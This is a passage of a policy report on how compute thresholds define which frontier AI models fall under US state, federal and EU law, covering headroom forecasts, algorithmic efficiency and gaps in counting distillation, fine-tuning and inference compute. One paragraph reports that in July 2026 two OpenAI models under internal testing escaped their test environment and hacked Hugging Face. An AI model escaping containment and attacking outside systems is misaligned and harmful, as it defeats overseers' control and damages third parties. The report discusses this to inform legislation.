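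That is a good reason to measure compute, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold above every existing model. The developer of a harmless model caught by the filter has to file a notice and run some tests, whereas the regulator may never look at a dangerous model that the filter misses. When the duties are light, this difference favours a low threshold. The main drawback of a low threshold is the demand on the regulator's time. The staff analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a hypothetical agency overwhelmed by harmless models trained with 10^26 operations when models a thousand times larger also exist. Heim and Koessler do not claim to know the right level, because nobody knows much about the risk at each scale.

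### The same number from 2023 to 2026

Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to replace the placeholder threshold of 10^26 with technical conditions. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. More than a year later, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, still treated 10^26 as the operative threshold for general models.

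Wiener used the same threshold in SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. The bill passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later with the same threshold and lighter duties. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December. Its final text follows SB 53 in defining which models it covers.

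Illinois came next with SB 315. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other laws. By July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed it among the state statutes that a federal bill would affect.

That bill grew out of a discussion draft by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defined a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of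 the same framework. The bill went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

| Measure | Date | Threshold (operations) | Largest model then known | Headroom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | 5 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | February to September 2024 | 10^26 | About 10^25, by Wiener's figure | 10 (5 with Epoch's figure for GPT-4) | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
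| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 10^25 | At least GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | 0.5 or less | In force since August 2024 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Below 1 | State law |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Below 1 | State law |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Below 1 | Awaiting signature in June 2026; on a list of state statutes in July |
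| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Below 1 | Never went beyond a draft; its successor, the FRONTIER Act, is in committee |

The threshold stayed the same as models grew large enough to exceed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists three models above 10^26 as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three came out before Newsom signed SB 53. The executive order and SB 1047 initially covered no existing model, and neither is in force. The state laws that followed covered a few models from the start. These counts rest on Epoch's estimates, since developers often do not publish their training compute. The heaviest duties under the state laws also depend on the developer's revenue.

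The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. If the estimate for GPT-4 is right, that model was already at twice the EU threshold when the AI Act passed. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026, but Sexton cites Epoch figures showing more than 30 above 10^25 already in June 2025. CSIS was counting notable models on the market, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the EU threshold covers several times as many models as the American one.

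The executive order's placeholder covered a general model only if it exceeded the 10^26 threshold. In the EU, a model that exceeds 10^25 is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and regulators can also designate a smaller model. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are heavier than those in the executive order, and existing models had already crossed the EU's threshold.

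A Michigan bill, HB 4668, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of computing operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the previous year. CSIS interprets these figures as an attempt to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already on the market and reportedly cost only $6 million. The bill was still at an early stage in mid-2026.

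### How long the class stays empty

Headroom can be turned into a forecast. Let T be the threshold and C_max the compute of the largest existing model, so that headroom is

H = T / C_max.

If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has reached C_max × g^t. A model first meets the definition when this equals T, which happens when g^t = H. Taking logarithms gives

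t = ln(H) / ln(g).

In October 2023, the threshold was 10^26 operations and GPT-4's training compute was about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold was about five times as high. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute since 2010 at about four times a year. At that rate, the largest model would reach the threshold in ln 5 / ln 4, or 1.16 years, which is late December 2024. If growth were five times a year, it would take one year, until the end of October 2024.

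Pistillo and Villalobos checked Epoch's database on 30 December 2024 and found no model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch estimated that its training compute exceeded the threshold. The first known crossing therefore came fifteen to sixteen months after the order, later than the forecasts of twelve and fourteen months. Training ends before release, so the run must have crossed the threshold somewhat earlier.

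The forecast's accuracy owed a little to luck. The formula assumes that the largest model is exactly on the growth trend on the day of adoption, but GPT-4 was already seven months old when Biden signed the order. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a first crossing between March and May 2024, nine to eleven months too early. A drafter who used the formula in 2023 could reasonably have expected the gap to last six to eighteen months.

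Because the formula uses logarithms, even large increases in the threshold delay the first crossing fairly little. At fourfold yearly growth, doubling the threshold adds six months and multiplying it by ten adds twenty. Errors in C_max shift the predicted date in the same way, and they are easy to make. In June 2024 the Assembly committee's staff described SB 1047's threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. A headroom of 10 gives a first crossing in early 2026, about a year later than the actual one. The error came largely from rounding GPT-4's compute down to 10^25. *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024), published in Politico that March, reported that models of this size did not exist but could within a year. Grok 3, a model of this size, came out eleven months later.

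The formula predicts only when the first model will cross the threshold. Fifteen months after Grok 3, CSIS counted just three models above it, partly because developers have found ways to improve models without ever-larger training runs. Epoch's projections, which Sexton cites, are that by 2030 239 models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 and 357 will exceed the European threshold of 10^25. If these projections are right, the two thresholds will then cover fairly similar groups of models, though a slowdown in the growth of training runs would lower both numbers.

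### Duties that begin before the model exists

President Trump revoked the executive order about four weeks before Grok 3 came out. As far as is publicly known, no finished model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations while the order was in force.

No finished model crossed the threshold while the order was in force, but some companies probably still had a duty to report, because the duty also covered companies that only intended to build such a model. Heim and Koessler describe it as covering "ongoing or planned activities". A model released in February 2025 must have been in preparation during 2024, so its developer would have had something to report months before the model existed.

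SB 1047 would also have applied before there was a model to regulate. The June 2024 text required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety protocol. Data centre operators would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model and assess whether the customer meant to do so. That duty could apply even if the customer was training something smaller, or not training a model at all.

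SB 53 applies slightly later in the process. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or "intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that has a plan and the chips is not covered until it starts training. Once it does, the intended total counts, so the company cannot put off its duties until it reaches the threshold.

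Counting released models above a threshold can therefore make a rule seem to cover less than it does. The gap is largest for duties to report and prepare, and smallest for duties triggered by release.

### What sponsors said about covering no current model

Wiener openly acknowledged that SB 1047 covered no existing model. His press release on the California Senate website described systems at the threshold as "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". The Assembly committee's staff, who supported the bill, wrote that it dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". This was partly a selling point for Wiener, because he could add that the bill would impose duties on a handful of very large developers and no new ones on startups.

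He also gave a safety reason in his statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Safety tests, he said, had found no hazardous capabilities in existing models but had found warning signs that much larger models might have them. The largest models were at about 10^25. He argued that testing before release became prudent beyond 10^26, because without it nobody could rule out that the next generation was dangerous.

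The argument supports testing models larger than any yet trained, but it doesn't explain the gap between the largest existing model and the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been larger than GPT-4 and just as untested, but it would have fallen below the threshold. If the concern was the next generation of models, a threshold just above the largest existing one would have fit better. Wiener could answer that he meant "substantially larger" models, and that sharing a round number with the federal government was worth some loss of precision. The committee's staff pointed out that the bill used the executive order's threshold, and a company that had already counted its operations for the federal government would not have needed a second method for California.

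The Assembly committee's staff were less sure that the threshold was right. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for events such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They wrote that as training data and model designs improved, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause such harm, and they noted that the EU had set its threshold at that level. They also allowed that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless. Their solution was to let a regulator change the threshold later.

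### SB 1047's two definitions

The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 and the version that reached the governor both covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither covered any model known at the time, but they would have differed in which later models they covered.

The May version also had an equivalence clause, which covered models below the threshold if they could be expected to match, on commonly used benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the standard was fixed at 2024 performance, the bill would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as developers learned to match it with less compute. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, the aim was to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harms as the right metric changed.

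An earlier draft also had the words "in 2024" in the compute test. Read literally, they could have limited the test to models trained in 2024, when no known model crossed the threshold, and so left the definition permanently empty. According to a footnote in the staff's analysis, the words were left over from previous amendments, and Wiener had agreed to delete them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists an Assembly amendment on 5 June. By the committee hearing on 18 June, the $100 million cost condition had replaced the equivalence clause. The developer would have to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A separate provision applied to large modifications of models already covered.

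The cost condition made the real threshold depend on the price of computing. If one operation costs p dollars, a model had to exceed the larger of 10^26 and $100 million / p operations to be covered. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and that the price then fell by 30% a year. After three years the same run would cost about $34 million, and a developer would need about 2.9 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The cost condition would therefore have raised the real threshold over time, while the equivalence clause would have lowered it.

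Opponents' main objection to the equivalence clause was that it was unclear. In a May 2024 coalition letter, the software industry association SIIA (2024) wrote that nobody could tell what a model in this category would look like. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and said that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, who were not opponents, agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

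This objection was stronger than those who raised it could have known, because the clause compared each new model with one trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and as far as anyone knows, no such model existed. Before training, a developer would have had to estimate its own model's performance and compare it with the estimated performance of a model that nobody had built.

Better drafting, such as naming the tests and the scores, could have fixed that, but it would not have satisfied people who disliked the clause's purpose. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a fear that the rules would, over time, "ensnare smaller models" of similar general capability. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, Wiener said that the bill was not meant for startups or people building smaller models, and that he wanted it to be "light touch". The blogger thezvi wrote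 in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a guide to the changes, that the new definition "severely weakens" the bill.

Which side is right depends on the purpose of the 10^26 threshold. If serious danger begins with models at the 2024 standard, a small company's cheap model of equal ability is as dangerous as a large company's expensive one, and the law should cover both. If the threshold was only a precaution against an unfamiliar scale, models of that ability might turn out to be harmless, and by 2030 the clause would have put safety duties on ordinary products. Wiener's statement to the Senate committee fits the second view better, since he said only that hazardous capabilities could not be ruled out. On that view, the sensible course was to let a regulator drop the clause once evidence showed that such models were harmless.

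Newsom vetoed the bill even though the equivalence clause had been removed. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The clause would have partly addressed this objection by covering smaller general-purpose models, but it would have done little about specialised ones because it relied on tests of general performance.

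### Who can move the line

A fixed compute threshold is easier to defend if someone can correct it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move it in either direction. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers build the same capability with less compute. They also give two reasons to raise it: cheaper computing brings in smaller firms, and experience may show that models just above the threshold are safe.

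The last version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency raise or lower the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million condition. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that California might need a new statute if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. In the EU, the Commission itself can amend the threshold. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the director of a federal standards centre would have issued yearly recommendations on the definitions starting in 2028.

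The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would grant a narrower power. A new official in the Commerce Department could "by regulation increase" the compute threshold but could not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and decide whether an increase was warranted. Under the Act's criteria, the official would choose the level that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If those advances made models at 5 × 10^25 dangerous, the criteria would support a lower threshold, but only Congress could set one.

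There is a reasonable argument for this design. Congress may not want an agency to extend its own reach to companies Congress never discussed, and relieving firms of a duty does them less harm than imposing one without a vote. But a power that only raises the threshold can also empty a class that has members. If the largest model stood at 5 × 10^26 and the official raised the threshold to 10^27, headroom would rise from 0.2 to 2, and the class would stay empty for about six months at fourfold annual growth. The states could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws.

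## How capable models come to stay under a fixed compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow, but developers also keep learning to build better models with less compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. The threshold in the American state laws is 10^26 operations, so some of the most capable models of 2026 fell below it.

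### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, repeated it on X the same day. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) by IT之家, a Chinese technology site. He conceded that publishing the number had a competitive downside.

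The figure includes post-training, the stages after pre-training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post from the following day, reports that McCandlish confirmed this on X. Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. It is less clear whether the figure includes compute spent on other models that helped train these.

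Anthropic did not say which models it meant, and "most" allows for exceptions. The statement also covered only released models, not the stronger ones Anthropic was using internally. The most likely exceptions are the largest models, Mythos and Fable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, guessed from Anthropic's total computing supply that Mythos took about 10^27 operations. According to a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, Mythos was plausibly among the first models big enough to make full use of that much computing.

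Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, wrote that the disclosure was consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 exceeding 10^26, and that it likely meant several Opus 4 models were below that threshold. He had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26, which was at least three times too high if his new guess is right. Epoch's estimates of which models exceed the threshold could contain similar errors.

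A claim of efficient training makes a company look good, and nobody outside Anthropic can check this one. But McCandlish used it to argue for regulating more of Anthropic's models. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed it trained models more efficiently. A company that wanted to keep its models outside the law would have had little reason to publish the number.

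### Duties on models and duties on developers

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still come from a company covered by SB 53, because a single large enough model brings its developer under the law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Some duties apply to the whole company. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, according to California Legislature's *SB 53*, report its assessments of the risk from using frontier models internally. Other duties apply to particular models, mainly the transparency report at release, which the law requires only for frontier models.

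Suppose a large developer has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and three others with 8 × 10^25 each. The developer needs a company-wide framework, but it needs a transparency report only for the first model. A rival that trained each of its four models with 8 × 10^25 operations needs neither, even if its models are better.

Anthropic is probably in the first developer's position. If Mythos or Fable took more than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53's company-wide duties apply to Anthropic, but it could release a smaller Opus model without the report the law requires for a frontier model. If none of its models exceeded the threshold, SB 53 would not cover Anthropic. The same should hold under New York's RAISE Act, which shares SB 53's definition. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

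Kaplan expects the problem to grow. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, recounts his view that a developer that put no limits on the pace of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, a company that has already trained a frontier model would remain a frontier developer, but a newcomer that never trained one would have no duties, however capable its models were.

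SB 53 once had a broader definition. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One change excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Another removed a provision that let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. That power might have offered a way to respond as models became more efficient.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models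 during training and evaluation. The two explanations are compatible, but they call for separate amendments, because a lower compute threshold would not by itself create a duty to report incidents during testing, and such a duty would not apply to a model that the definition excludes.

In November 2026 a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended baseline standards for all AI companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If California applied such standards to all companies, a developer could not avoid them by keeping each training run small.

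### How far the threshold has drifted

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose that each year developers need a times less compute to reach the same performance. A run of T operations is then worth a × T of the original operations after one year and a² × T after two. After t years, a model just under the threshold has effective compute of

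E = T × a^t.

President Biden set the 10^26 threshold on 30 October 2023, about 3.1 years before Anthropic's disclosure. The table shows how different rates of progress would have affected the threshold over that time.

| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Total gain over 3.1 years | Effective compute just under 10^26, in 2023 operations | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 2023 run of 10^26 |
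|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | About 6 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | About 30 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | About 260 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

In 2023 the threshold was five times GPT-4's training compute. By December 2026, a model trained with just under that amount would have had about 150 times GPT-4's effective compute if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year (a = 3), and about 1,300 times if it grew sixfold each year (a = 6).

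By the same arithmetic, a developer can match a model trained with C operations using only the threshold amount, T, after ln(C / T) / ln(a) years. If Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 operations for Mythos is right, then by about mid-2028 at a = 3, or mid-2027 at a = 6, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match the version that Anthropic released in April 2026.

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would undo only part of the drift. A tenfold cut offsets about 2.1 years of progress at a = 3 and 1.3 years at a = 6, but 3.1 years have passed.

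### How well anyone knows the rate

The annual rate of algorithmic progress matters a great deal because it compounds. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over 3.1 years, the range gives a total gain of anywhere from 6-fold to about 170-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote with another group, put the rate at about sixfold a year. It used scores on many benchmarks, whereas the earlier estimate was based on how well models predicted text. Benchmark scores also reflect improvements from post-training, which may explain part of the difference.

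Neither kind of estimate can easily separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs, because newer models usually have both. A small change in the statistical model can therefore change how much progress is attributed to each.

The rate may also differ with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one technique saves 10% on a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If real techniques behave like this, measurements on small models understate the drift at 10^26. Comparisons between successive frontier models could overstate it, since some of their gains would have appeared only because the runs got larger.

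The rate also need not stay constant. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. 机器之心 cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, without an equally large acceleration in a broad index of capabilities. This is some evidence that training methods changed, but it doesn't provide a single new value for *a*.

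Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time than it is for any particular rate of decline. It shows that at least one developer could advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations of training compute, but Anthropic did not publish the exact compute used for each model or the compute an equivalent model would have needed in 2023.

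### Growth, purpose and intent

Larger training runs, by contrast, push more models over a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A law can therefore cover more models every year and still miss some of the best, if smaller models outperform the large ones it covers.

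Whether drift is a fault depends on the threshold's purpose, as with SB 1047's equivalence clause. If the threshold was only a precaution against an unfamiliar scale, a regulator could reasonably decide that some of the models now below it need no special attention. Drift is harder to defend if the threshold was meant to identify the most capable models of the day, because some of those were below it in 2026.

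Capable models can come to stay under a compute threshold such as SB 53's even when their developers aren't trying to avoid the law. Companies save compute because it is expensive, and they make smaller models because these are faster and cheaper to run. Laboratories with fewer chips have an even stronger reason to save compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how they can develop better algorithms, copy the leaders' innovations and train on stronger models' outputs.

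A compute threshold may give companies a further incentive to keep training compute low. Kaushik warned of this in 2023, and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argued the same about the EU's threshold. But low training compute is not evidence that a company responded to that incentive, since it would usually want the savings anyway.

### What goes into the total

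The formula takes the total number of operations as given, but laws differ in which computing they count. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The RAISE Act probably counts the same computing.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute from the hardware they used or the design of the model. The total includes all computing that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters, its adjustable internal numbers. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by AI) among the computing that counts toward the total.

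Before those guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for legal gaps in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. The last column lists the fixes they proposed.

| Use of computing | SB 53 and RAISE | EU guidelines | Pistillo and Villalobos's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Include fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute |
| Distillation from a larger model | The student's own training; no mention of the teacher's | The student's training and the data generated for it | Assume a saving of up to tenfold |
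| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Included | No separate repair |
| Expansion of an earlier model | Included if it is a material modification | Included where it changes the model's parameters | Adjust for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| Computing when people use the model | Not included | Not included | Take it into account |

These repairs would count compute-saving methods as an equivalent amount of ordinary training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their conversion rates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, so the rates are better evidence that the gaps exist than of how large a correction should be.

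### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Even when a threshold counts post-training compute, a model can become much more capable without crossing it, because an operation used for post-training can improve a model much more than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind policy staff, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to reason before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on a difficult science test and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thought the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI had not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could receive 10% more compute in post-training and remain under the threshold.

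According to 机器之心, Anthropic's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, scores OpenAI's o3 at 149 and GPT-4.5 at 137. CSIS lists GPT-4.5, but not o3, among models above 10^26. If that list is right, the threshold covered only the lower-scoring model.

The 15% cut-off that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed looks too high in light of o1. They based it on a finding that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it used 14.4% of the original compute. Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, so their rule would have closed a gap at the time. But it would have left out reasoning training that used less than 10% and produced much larger gains. SB 53's simple sum is better here because it has no minimum.

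The compute used for reasoning training may not stay small. Epoch AI estimated that it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase would make the two equal and nearly double the total. Some models would then cross the threshold because of reinforcement learning. However, Anthropic's figure already includes that stage, and most of its models were still below 10^26.

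A compute threshold is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. If the change is significant, the EU guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model, with its own duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative test as whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot know that figure and the original model has systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

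Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and company B modifies it using another 2 × 10^25. A's model is already well above the EU threshold, but B's modification used only about 22% as much compute as the original training, so B would probably not become a provider under the EU rule. Under SB 53, the combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But neither company has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross SB 53's threshold by itself, so on a literal reading of the law the frontier model would have no frontier developer.

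A series of modifications raises a similar problem in the EU. If two companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, neither exceeds the one-third threshold, but the final model has had 69% more training compute than the original. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find the changes significant. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* notes that the assessment of systemic risk must continue throughout a model's life.

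SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount instead. Under its final version, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a relative one when the original developer keeps its compute secret. But as with the main threshold, more capable models would fall below it as fine-tuning became more efficient.

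### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the compute already used to train the teacher. In an early example described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of a language model called BERT while using 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10^27 operations could produce a student trained with 3 × 10^25. The ratio comes from small early models and may not hold for the largest ones. Distillation is now common. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

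The total compute behind a distilled model includes its own training, the training of the teacher model it imitates, and the teacher's generation of answers for it to learn from. SB 53's definition mentions only the model's own training and later modifications. The EU total also includes compute used to generate training data, but the teacher's earlier training is harder to read into that rule. Nesov speculated that Anthropic may have distilled one of its Opus 4 models partly from Mythos, which would let the model benefit from a very large training run without having a large compute total of its own.

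The gap is widest when a developer never releases the teacher. SB 53 would then require no transparency report for the teacher, and none for the student if its training took fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer would still have its company-wide duties, including assessing the risks of using the teacher internally. The tenfold adjustment that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would treat a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations as if it had taken up to 2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

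Synthetic data can greatly change the compute total even without distillation in this strict sense. Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of it. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and a quarter as much again to generate data, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU method. The total would stay at 9 × 10^25 under California's SB 53 if that law, which doesn't mention synthetic data, excludes it.

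Models also check and filter data, design practice tasks and grade answers. Reward models, which supply the grades for reinforcement learning, must also be trained, and developers may generate millions of responses to train them. OpenAI researchers credited a strong grading system with helping their model win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI found that existing compute rules did not count the compute used to build such systems.

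A rule could count all of these uses, but the developer would then have to divide shared computing between models. If one reward model helps train five products, a regulator could assign all of the reward model's computing to each product, a fifth to each, or all of it to the first. SB 53's narrower total is easier to audit, but it leaves out computing that improves the model.

### Reuse of earlier models

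Developers often build on a model they already have. In kickstarting, an existing model guides a new one during its early training. Reincarnation carries over learning from an earlier training run. In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and trains it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of compute. With a 76% saving, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations from scratch needs 2.4 × 10^25.

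Rules that count compute across all training rounds deal with the simplest cases. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later adds three rounds of 1.5 × 10^25 each, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 in the third round. SB 53 would cover the model from then on, provided the developer treats the successive versions as modifications of the same model.

It is less clear how to count compute when a developer uses an old model to guide a new one with a different design. The new model has no continuous training history to add up, even though it began with knowledge that took earlier computing to acquire. If both models were below the threshold, neither Biden's order nor the AI Act clearly covered the new one. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the compute saving they propose for distillation, which is up to tenfold.

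### Compute spent when the model runs

None of the three laws counts the compute that a finished model uses to reason for longer or make several attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more of this compute than usual can replace about 99% of training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

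Tools can also make a model more capable. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which gives an ordinary Claude model access to files and programs and makes it a much better programmer without further training. The model's training compute is the same whether it answers one question in a chat window or works through a large software project.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes computing done while the public uses a model from similar computing done in a training programme. For example, a company may have a model reason at length and then train its successor on the results. The EU method could count that computing towards the total as synthetic data generation, but it does not count the same reasoning when a customer pays for it after release.

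Adding run-time computing to the training total would be hard to administer. One customer may use a thousand times more computing than another on the same question, and a popular model would accumulate a huge total just by answering easy questions. A regulator could instead require tests with the longest reasoning time and the best tools that customers can buy. The regulator would still need a way to choose which models to test, and Heim and Koessler give that role to compute thresholds.

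## Revenue floors, cut-off dates and classified tests that narrow the class

A model can exceed a law's compute threshold and still fall outside the law, because many laws set other conditions. The duties may apply only to developers above a certain revenue, only to models released after a set date, or only to models that the developer releases. In June 2026 President Trump introduced a different kind of condition, a test of hacking ability whose pass mark is secret.

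### How conditions combine

Let A be the set of developers that meet one condition and B the set that meet another. Then

(A and B) ⊆ A ⊆ (A or B),

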